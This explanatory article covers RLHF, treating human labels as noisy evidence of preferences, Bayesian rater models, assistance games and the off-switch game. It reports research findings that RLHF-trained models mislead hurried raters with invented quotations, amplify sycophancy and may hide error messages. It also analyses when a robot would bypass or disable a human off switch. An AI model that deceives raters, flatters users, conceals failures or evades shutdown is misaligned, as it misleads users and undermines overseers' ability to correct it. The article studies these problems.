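# Human Feedback as Noisy Evidence of Preferences Rather Than as the Target

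## What it means to treat feedback as evidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Chatbot developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions in ways people like. Developers can treat the judgements as the goal itself, so that a good answer is whatever people rate highly, or as evidence, often faulty, about what people want. The literature on treating ratings as evidence is older than chatbots, and this approach leads to a different system design.

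The difference matters when raters make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, the model picked the wrong one of two answers and backed it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater accepted it, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Three minutes was too short to check the answer against a passage of several thousand words.

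This rater was not unusual. Before RLHF, raters accepted 41% of the models' wrong answers in one set-up and 47% in another, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. After RLHF, they accepted 65% and 70%, which is worse than a coin toss. Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code in an article on the conference blog ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions had become unanswerable, and that the automatic judge was never given the passages. When they repaired one of the set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.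 Their criticism concerns how the persuasive wrong answers arose and does not overturn the finding that people with three minutes believed them.

A confident tone can make human raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful counts. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. Across all answers, assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality scores, though this doesn't show whether confident answers earn higher scores or good answers seem more confident.

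### From labels to a trained system

A label is one recorded human judgement of a system's output, usually a choice of the better of two answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later work adapts. The researchers trained simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a neural network that scores each clip, so that the further one clip's score was above the other's, the higher its predicted chance of being picked. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the system's behaviour to raise its score. With about an hour of human labelling, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how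 to write a reward by hand.

Developers of language models replaced the clips with written answers and kept the rest of the method, usually adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The target, the quantity that training maximizes, is the reward model's score, which is a prediction of labels.

Wen and colleagues separate the reward developers want (the answer is correct) from the reward hurried humans give and from the score used in training. More labels bring the training score closer to hurried humans' judgments but don't make those judgments more accurate.

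### Why more labels do not always help

Suppose raters compare two answers and all want to pick the correct one, but each has a 30% chance of pressing the wrong button. About 70% of labels will favour the correct answer. That share is uncertain by roughly five percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000, so the correct answer should win with either number of labels. Now suppose that 30% of raters check the facts, while 70% choose the answer that sounds more confident, which is the wrong one. Only 30% of labels favour the correct answer, and collecting 10,000 labels gives an equally precise estimate of that misleading share.

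In symbols, the average of n ratings misses the truth by b + ē. The term ē is the average of the random slips, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term b is the systematic error, a mistake that recurs in one direction, and it does not shrink at all. Survey researchers have long worked with this split, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) carries it over to the labels used in machine learning. The raters need not influence one another for b to survive. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out, a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation even if every rater works independently. (Their own candidate for such a shift, the stress of annotation work, is so far a hypothesis.)

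Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This assumption accounts for occasional mistakes, but not for a rater who is consistently wrong.

Raters do make systematic errors, though these vary with the setting. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on a public site where users compare chatbots that search the web. Users' votes correlated almost as strongly with citations irrelevant to the claim they accompanied as with citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The result is only a correlation, and it rests on about 800 conversations that a language model checked. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly favoured citations that supported the claim. The degree to which citations mislead people therefore probably differs between settings,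 and anyone who wants to correct for the error has to know who the raters were and what they were rating.

Reward models show the same kind of bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was prefaced with an admission of doubt, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had that preface. The test cannot show how much of this came from raters and how much from the fitting. Attempts to correct a bias can also overshoot. An older model in the set overvalued long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that fault, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

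### What RLHF does with a systematic error

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is false, is the most thoroughly worked-out example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the error from raters to the finished system under assumptions favorable to RLHF. It assumes that the reward model has unlimited labels and capacity, and that optimization is exact. Exact optimization here means that training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

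Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with it. Training changes that chance by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is a positive scaling constant. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify. Under light training the comparison reduces to whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average.

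If raters' choices follow the form that the reward model assumes, agreeing answers earn more reward than corrections on average exactly when the log-odds of a rater picking agreement over correction, averaged over pairs of answers, is positive. This average can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 60% of raters pick the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% pick the correction. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

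All of this happens because the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. A shortage of data isn't the cause, since the labels are assumed to be unlimited.

To test how often the condition holds in practice, Shapira and colleagues inserted a user's mistaken belief into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. These experiments start from finished reward models, so they test only the step from reward to behaviour. The evidence for the step from raters to reward is the theorem and earlier findings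 that raters favour answers matching a user's views. Real training also uses finite data and imperfect optimizers, which could change the size of the effect and perhaps, in some cases, its direction.

### Labels as observations of something else

Calling a label mistaken assumes there is something it can be wrong about. This is usually called the person's latent preferences, written θ, meaning what the person wants. Nobody observes θ directly, so it has to be inferred. In the open-access case θ is easy to guess. The rater was paid more for a correct judgement and wanted the right answer, but approved the wrong one.

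Other questions, such as how to handle a career choice or a family quarrel, have no answer key. For these, θ could be the person's idealized preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had thought it over. No rater has ever given a label in that condition, so no label records those preferences. A system that maximizes predicted labels is therefore aiming at something else, and strong optimization will find the cases where the two differ. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) accordingly describes reward models as optimization targets rather than accurate representations of human values.

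There may also be no stable preference behind a label, even though the notation suggests one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that people probably do have stable preferences where one answer is plainly better than the other. For contested questions of value, anyone who infers preferences from labels has to assume a single fixed θ or replace that assumption with another.

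The proposed response to mistaken labels is to make θ, what people actually want, the system's target and to treat labels as observations of it. The system keeps a range of hypotheses about θ and updates them by Bayes's rule as labels arrive, weighing each label by how likely a person with given preferences would be to produce it. If raters would approve a wrong answer nearly as readily as a right one, their approval should change the system's estimate very little. While the system remains uncertain about θ, it has a reason to defer, that is, to let a human's decision override its current estimate, because the human's objection is itself information about θ.

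The idea grew out of robotics and machine learning. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a standard definition of inverse reinforcement learning as the task of working out, from measurements of someone's behaviour over time, the reward function that the behaviour optimizes. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, and its basic form assumes that the person acts optimally. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) saw two flaws in using it directly. A robot that watches someone make coffee each morning should not come to want coffee for itself, and a person who silently makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly. They proposed a cooperative game, now often called an assistance game, in which the human and robot share one reward but only the human knows at the start what it is.

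A year later, Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF and presented it as a special case of that game in which the human can only state preferences. They described the reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgements, but they made little use of uncertainty about it. They trained several reward models and used the disagreement among them to choose which clips to show the contractors next. The system being trained maximized the average score, and nothing in the design made it more cautious when the reward models disagreed. The two lines of work then developed so separately that Lambert and colleagues remarked that the RLHF literature hardly mentions inverse reinforcement learning. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell presented the original idea to a general audience as a programme for AI as a whole. He proposed that machines should have the satisfaction of human preferences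 as their only objective, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

The main objection to treating feedback as evidence is that inferring preferences from labels requires a human model, an assumption about how likely a person with given preferences is to give each label. Designers write this model themselves, and if it is wrong, the system will draw wrong conclusions with growing confidence. They cannot detect the error from observed behaviour alone, because the same choices fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes.

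Three questions remain. Can the inference recover what people want from labels that contain systematic errors? Does deference follow from uncertainty, and does it last as the system learns? Who supplies the model of the human if it cannot be learned from the data?

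## How a label changes beliefs about preferences

Bayes's rule determines how far a label should shift a system's beliefs about θ, what the person wants. The system starts with a prior, P(θ), which gives each hypothesis about θ a probability before any labels arrive. It also needs a human model, P(label | θ), the probability that a person who wants θ would give that label. The updated probability, called the posterior, is

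P(θ | label) = P(label | θ) × P(θ) / P(label).

The denominator is the probability of the label averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. It cancels when two hypotheses are compared, so the rule is simpler in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the label's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the label is equally probable under both, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next label.

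### The Boltzmann model of a rater

The most common human model describes a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks better options more often than worse ones. The probability of picking option c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of option c to someone who wants θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (In the earlier formula for sycophancy, the same letter stood for the strength of training.) At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

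With only two answers, y₁ and y₂, the formula reduces to

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

Setting β to one gives the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to chess ratings. The gap between two rewards predicts how often a rater picks the better clip, just as the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so comparisons can never show whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

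If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution with the highest entropy, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. This means it assumes nothing else about how the person errs. The larger the average shortfall, the lower β. This is a theoretical reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about the rater, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Whether they do is essentially an empirical question, according to Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*.

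With β at one, a rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when it is better by one unit and 95% of the time when it is better by three, so mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Under the formula, a Boltzmann-rational rater never picks the worse answer more than half the time, so with enough labels the majority is always right.

### Ten labels, worked through

Suppose a system doesn't know whether a user wants flattery or accuracy. Under hypothesis F, the flattering answer is worth one unit more to the user than the accurate one, and under hypothesis A it is worth one unit less. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and β is one. Each label then favours flattery with a probability of about 73% if F is true and about 27% if A is true. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.72, so each label for flattery multiplies the odds of F by e and each label for accuracy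 divides them by e.

Seven of ten labels favour flattery. Each of those seven multiplies the odds of F by e, and each of the other three divides them by e. The odds go from even to e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the probability of F rises from 50% to 98%.

The result is sensitive to β. With β at 0.5, the same labels give odds of e², about 7 to 1, and with β at 2 they give e⁸, about 3,000 to 1. A designer who overestimates how reliable raters are will build an overconfident system. The prior matters less here. With β at 1, a system that began at 10 to 1 against F would still end at about 5 to 1 in favour of F. If raters tend to approve flattery regardless of what they want, all of these odds greatly overstate the evidence from the ten labels.

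Bayes's rule also compares only the hypotheses that the designer included. Under this model the odds depend only on how many more labels one answer gets than the other, so 52 labels for flattery and 48 for accuracy also give 55 to 1 for F. But F predicts about 73 labels for flattery in a hundred and A predicts about 27, so neither fits. A third hypothesis, that the user has no preference between the two answers, makes the 52–48 split about 22,000 times more probable than F does. A system without that hypothesis would be confident in F and could not represent the better explanation.

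### Evidence other than comparisons

People also reveal what they want in ways other than comparing answers. Jeon and colleagues fit many of these into the Boltzmann formula by treating each as a choice, which they call a reward-rational choice. The designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", which translates each option into robot behaviour whose reward the system can calculate.

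| What the person does | The options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration itself |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
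| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | The average over all paths that comply |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |

Switching off is a two-option choice, so the arithmetic is the same as for a comparison. Suppose that finishing the planned path is either two units worse than stopping or one unit better, and that β is one. The person has an 88% chance of pressing the switch in the first case and a 27% chance in the second, so pressing it shifts the odds by about 3 to 1 towards the path being harmful. Not pressing it shifts the odds by about 6 to 1 towards the path being useful.

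That second inference is wrong if the person had left the room. Nobody observes the set of options in cases like this, and Jeon and colleagues name getting this set wrong as a major concern for reward learning. The grounding can also be wrong. They cite experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. A system that treats praise as a fixed amount of reward would misread their feedback.

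When a person can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence of their preferences. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid towards a goal, with lava in the way, and a person who could either nudge the robot onto another path or switch it off. In one layout, every available nudge led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that considered the nudges the person had declined to give could rule out more reward functions than one that ignored them, and it performed better in new environments. The advantage grew with the simulated person's skill at picking the right kind of feedback and vanished when the person picked at random.

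### A written reward as an observation

The last row of the table applies even to designers who write down exactly what they want a robot to maximize. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward function with certain situations in mind and test it only there. They propose that a robot should infer what the designer wanted from what the designer wrote, using the model

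P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the average value, under θ, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A designer who wants θ will probably write a reward that produces behaviour with high value under θ in the environments they considered.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt and grass, preferring dirt. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function doesn't include it. If the training map has no lava, she is exactly as likely to write this reward function if she is indifferent to lava as if she wants the robot to avoid it at almost any cost. Seeing the reward function therefore doesn't change the prior odds between these two hypotheses, and the robot remains uncertain about lava while it becomes more confident about grass.

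Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a sensor reading for each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and nothing labelled lava as a separate category. Robots that treated the written reward as an observation entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took it literally. They also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and headed for targets that both sensors recognized. All methods did worse when the reward function scored the output of a terrain classifier. The robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The others had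 only the classified terrain to reason from, which made it harder to infer both what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

Inference alone did not keep the robots out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that maximizes expected reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of its posterior. They therefore had the robot sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. This rule would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer had forgotten to mention.

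The experiment involved no human designers. The researchers either drew the written rewards at random or fixed them in advance, and their model of the designer's errors was simple. They left systematic errors to later work. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, just as the 52–48 example needed the hypothesis of no preference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the further assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. That is easier to accept for lava than for contested questions on which people may have no settled preference.

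### How this differs from RLHF

RLHF already treats labels as noisy evidence. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model by choosing the rewards that minimize a quantity called cross-entropy loss. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing

Σ log P(chosen answer over rejected answer),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability and the sum runs over all the labels. This is the likelihood of the labels, calculated with the same formula that gave odds of 55 to 1. They also penalized large weights in the network, which works mathematically like a prior that favours small weights. Dumoulin and colleagues proved that if raters do choose by this rule, a reward model that minimizes the loss exactly recovers their underlying preferences, up to an added constant. A simulation with about 33,000 comparisons recovered a preference curve with two peaks.

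Ordinary RLHF keeps a single estimate of the reward rather than a posterior. If seven out of ten labels favor the flattering answer, the best-fitting reward puts that answer 0.85 units ahead, and the estimate is the same if 700 out of 1,000 do. In a posterior, the plausible range for ten labels runs from roughly −0.5 to 2.2, so the user could still prefer accuracy, while for 1,000 labels it runs from about 0.7 to 1.0. Because the reward model keeps only the 0.85, later training treats both cases alike.

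Keeping a full posterior over the millions or billions of weights in a neural network is impractical, so researchers approximate it. Some train an ensemble of several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, while others apply Bayesian inference only to the network's last layer. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that Bayesian inference at the time was not good enough to track uncertainty about objectives in systems advanced enough to pose a threat.

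A posterior also doesn't determine how cautious a system should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two ways to turn an uncertain reward into the single number that RLHF needs. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious rule gives

μ − σ² / 2τ,

where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Take τ = 1, one answer with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and another with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The first answer has the higher mean, but it scores 0 and the second scores about 1.4. The cautious rule assumes that an adversary picks the reward, within limits. The other rule averages over the uncertainty without an adversary, and its sign is reversed: it adds σ²/2τ, so uncertain answers gain. Designers who want uncertainty to produce caution have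 to choose a rule that does this, or let the system learn more before it acts, as assistance games do.

The cautious rule works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives some evidence that it is. An ensemble of five models predicted preferences for 37,614 pairs of answers, and the average variance of its predictions was 0.0100 on the pairs it got wrong and 0.0057 on the pairs it got right. However, the paper counted a prediction as wrong if it disagreed with an automated judge. When the judge or the raters make the same mistake every time, all five models can learn that mistake and agree on the wrong answer.

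Ensembles therefore don't solve the problem of systematic error, and neither does a posterior on its own. The 55-to-1 odds came from Bayesian inference with the standard human model, and more labels in the same proportion would have made them more extreme. Bayesian inference helps because it allows a different P(label | θ). Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use one for people who can attend to only a few things at once. In their model, each feature of a task has its own β. A β of zero means the person ignored that feature, so their choice provides no evidence about how much they care about it. RLHF could mathematically use a richer likelihood too, but the standard version does not.

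### Choosing which question to ask

A system that tracks its uncertainty can use it to decide which comparison to show a rater next. The usual criterion is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty about θ:

gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | answer).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the flattery example, the gain from the first comparison is 0.16 bits. After the ten labels, the gain from another comparison of the same kind is 0.012 bits, so the system should ask about something else. If two answers are equally good under every hypothesis, the rater's choice is unpredictable but carries no information about θ, so the gain is zero.

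Christiano and colleagues used a cruder version of this, choosing clips by how much their reward models disagreed. The method made performance worse in some tasks, and they suggested that later work estimate the value of the information instead.

Merker and colleagues show how much the method can help when the system has a good estimate of its own uncertainty. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The demonstrator pays attention to some features, such as the distance to the laptop, and neglects others, such as the distance to the person. The system estimates which features the demonstrator neglected, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and chooses comparisons by information gain. After five questions, the learned reward performed 13% better on average than the one learned with the standard active method, and in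 the best case 30.8% better after four.

In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. The researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the diagnosis of which features people neglect. In some simulations, directing attention to one feature helped at first and then hurt, because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others.

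These tasks have a handful of features, and the calculation is much harder for language models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes it manageable by updating the posterior over only a small subspace of the network's weights after each answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble to choose which answers from 30 language models to compare. The data selected by its best methods matched or beat existing datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

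Those methods chose pairs in which one answer was likely to be much better than the other, rather than simply the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. Fine-tuning on the most uncertain pairs improved on the starting model by an average of 0.016, compared with 0.046 for randomly chosen pairs. For training reward models, the most uncertain pairs worked about as well as random ones. Melikidze and colleagues explain that fine-tuning benefits from clear contrasts, so the most informative question about θ need not produce the most useful training example.

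*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection protected one small model from occasional collapses in general ability. The method measured how varied a model's answers were and how far apart it scored them, which is different from measuring uncertainty about what people want. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this popular shortcut than against information gain.

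Both studies of language models used automated judges instead of human raters. Better questions reduce the number of labels a system needs, but they don't stop a rater from mistaking confidence for accuracy.

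## Assistance games and the incentive to accept correction

A system that picks its own questions is already acting while it learns. An assistance game extends this to everything the system does, so that it helps, asks, watches and waits within one task, and the person can respond at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game for a human and a robot, using these parts:

- the states s that the world can be in, and the probability of each next state after both players act
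- the actions open to the human, aH, and to the robot, aR
- a reward R(s, aH, aR; θ), which is the same for both players
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Chance picks θ at the start, and only the human sees it. In each round both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. The robot never observes the rewards themselves, which would give θ away. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total

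E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aHₜ, aRₜ; θ) ].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ. The robot can therefore discard the history of play once it has updated those probabilities. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still very hard at a realistic size.

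In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. The robot would infer that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She has an incentive to teach the robot, even though the rules don't require it, because teaching raises the reward they share.

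### Learning first and acting later

RLHF separates learning the reward from acting on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this kind of separation as a special case of their game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. The robot can get no more evidence about θ during deployment, so it maximizes the average reward under its beliefs, and its uncertainty no longer affects its choices.

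Uncertainty matters again when more evidence can still arrive. Asking a question, waiting, or starting with a step that is easy to undo may then be worth more than taking the action that looks best on average. Shah and colleagues (2020) made this case for assistance over reward learning. According to the summary in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a single policy both learns the reward and controls the robot's actions, so teaching and active learning can emerge without anyone designing them in.

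### Why approval earns nothing in itself

In RLHF, an answer that raters approve by mistake scores as well as one that deserves approval. In an assistance game a label is just one of the human's actions. It changes the robot's beliefs about θ, but the reward depends on what happens and on what the person wants. Winning approval for a bad answer would leave the robot with worse information and no extra reward. (R can formally depend on the human's action, so designers could still write a reward for approval into the game. Nothing in the definition requires it.)

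*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 to both the user and the assistant if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. The assistant's best strategy is therefore to reveal failures. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Lang and colleagues, who showed that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages because users who see no error give better feedback.

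This removes the incentive to seek approval for its own sake, but the robot can still misread approval. If it models raters as Boltzmann-rational and seven out of ten labels favor flattery, it will still infer that the user wants flattery.

### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stop people from switching it off. Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their game is a very small assistance game. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it has three options:

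1. Act at once, bypassing the human. Both players get U.
2. Propose the action and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
3. Switch itself off, for 0.

The human knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

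Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose first that the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is positive. If the action looks good on average, the robot gains by deferring because the human prevents harmful actions. The expected gain is the probability that U is negative times the average loss in those cases. If the action looks bad on average, deferring gains the robot the benefits it would have missed by switching itself off. Theorem 1 of the paper combines the two cases by showing that Δ equals the smaller of these two amounts. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

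This is a form of a standard result in decision theory: free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses it well. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive, and can use that information before anything irreversible happens. The result holds only if the human's choice is connected to U. If only lightning could switch the robot off, waiting would give a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

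The incentive depends heavily on how uncertain the robot is. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, Δ is about 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. Learning usually narrows the curve, so the incentive can fade over time.

### When the human makes mistakes

A simple case shows how far the result depends on the human's judgement. Let the action be worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and let the human judge it correctly with probability q. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability pq and a bad one with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Every other case ends with the robot off, for 0. The value of deferring is therefore

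10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1),

and the value of acting at once is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). Deferring beats acting exactly when q is greater than p. It beats switching off when q is greater than 1 − p, which is the harder condition to meet if p is below one half.

| Chance the action is good (p) | Chance the human is right (q) | Act | Defer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | Defer |
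| 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 | 7 | Act |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −8 | −1 | Switch off, for 0 |

The robot defers only when it estimates that the person's judgement is more reliable than its own. It will accept correction from someone who is right 80% of the time if it is 70% sure that its action is right, but not if it is 90% sure. The robot estimates q, the probability that the person is right, from its human model, so a mistake in that model can make it defer too much or too little.

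People rarely err equally often on good and bad actions. In one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, raters accepted 70% of wrong answers after RLHF. Suppose a human approves every good action and 70% of bad ones, and let p be 0.8. Acting is worth 6 and deferring is worth 6.6, so the robot defers. The bad action still goes ahead 14% of the time, compared with 20% if the robot had not asked. The robot has good reason to respect a veto that never blocks a good action, because it can't lower the expected reward, but this veto prevents only 30% of the harm.

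Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a human whose errors become rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that this human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / k)),

where k measures how noisy the person is. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with k as the reciprocal of the earlier β. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

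Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The term E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. Multiplied by the robot's uncertainty, it measures how much useful information the human's decision carries. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess, and the subtracted term is the value that would be lost if people made corrections at random. With μ = 1 and k = 1, a robot with σ = 2 has a Δ of about 0.21 and defers to this person, while a more confident robot with σ = 1 has a Δ of about −0.13 and acts without asking. If approval became less likely on average as actions got better, Δ would be negative however uncertain the robot was.

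"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example of justified defiance in which a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The paper concludes that the robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about what the person wants, combined with the assumption that the person is effective at choosing what they want. If the robot is certain, deferring is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational.

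Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations with a population of customers, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Inflating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

The theorem also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. In the table's second row, deferring is only one unit better than acting, so the robot would act if asking reduced the payoff by more than one unit. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. The theorem further assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had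 other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

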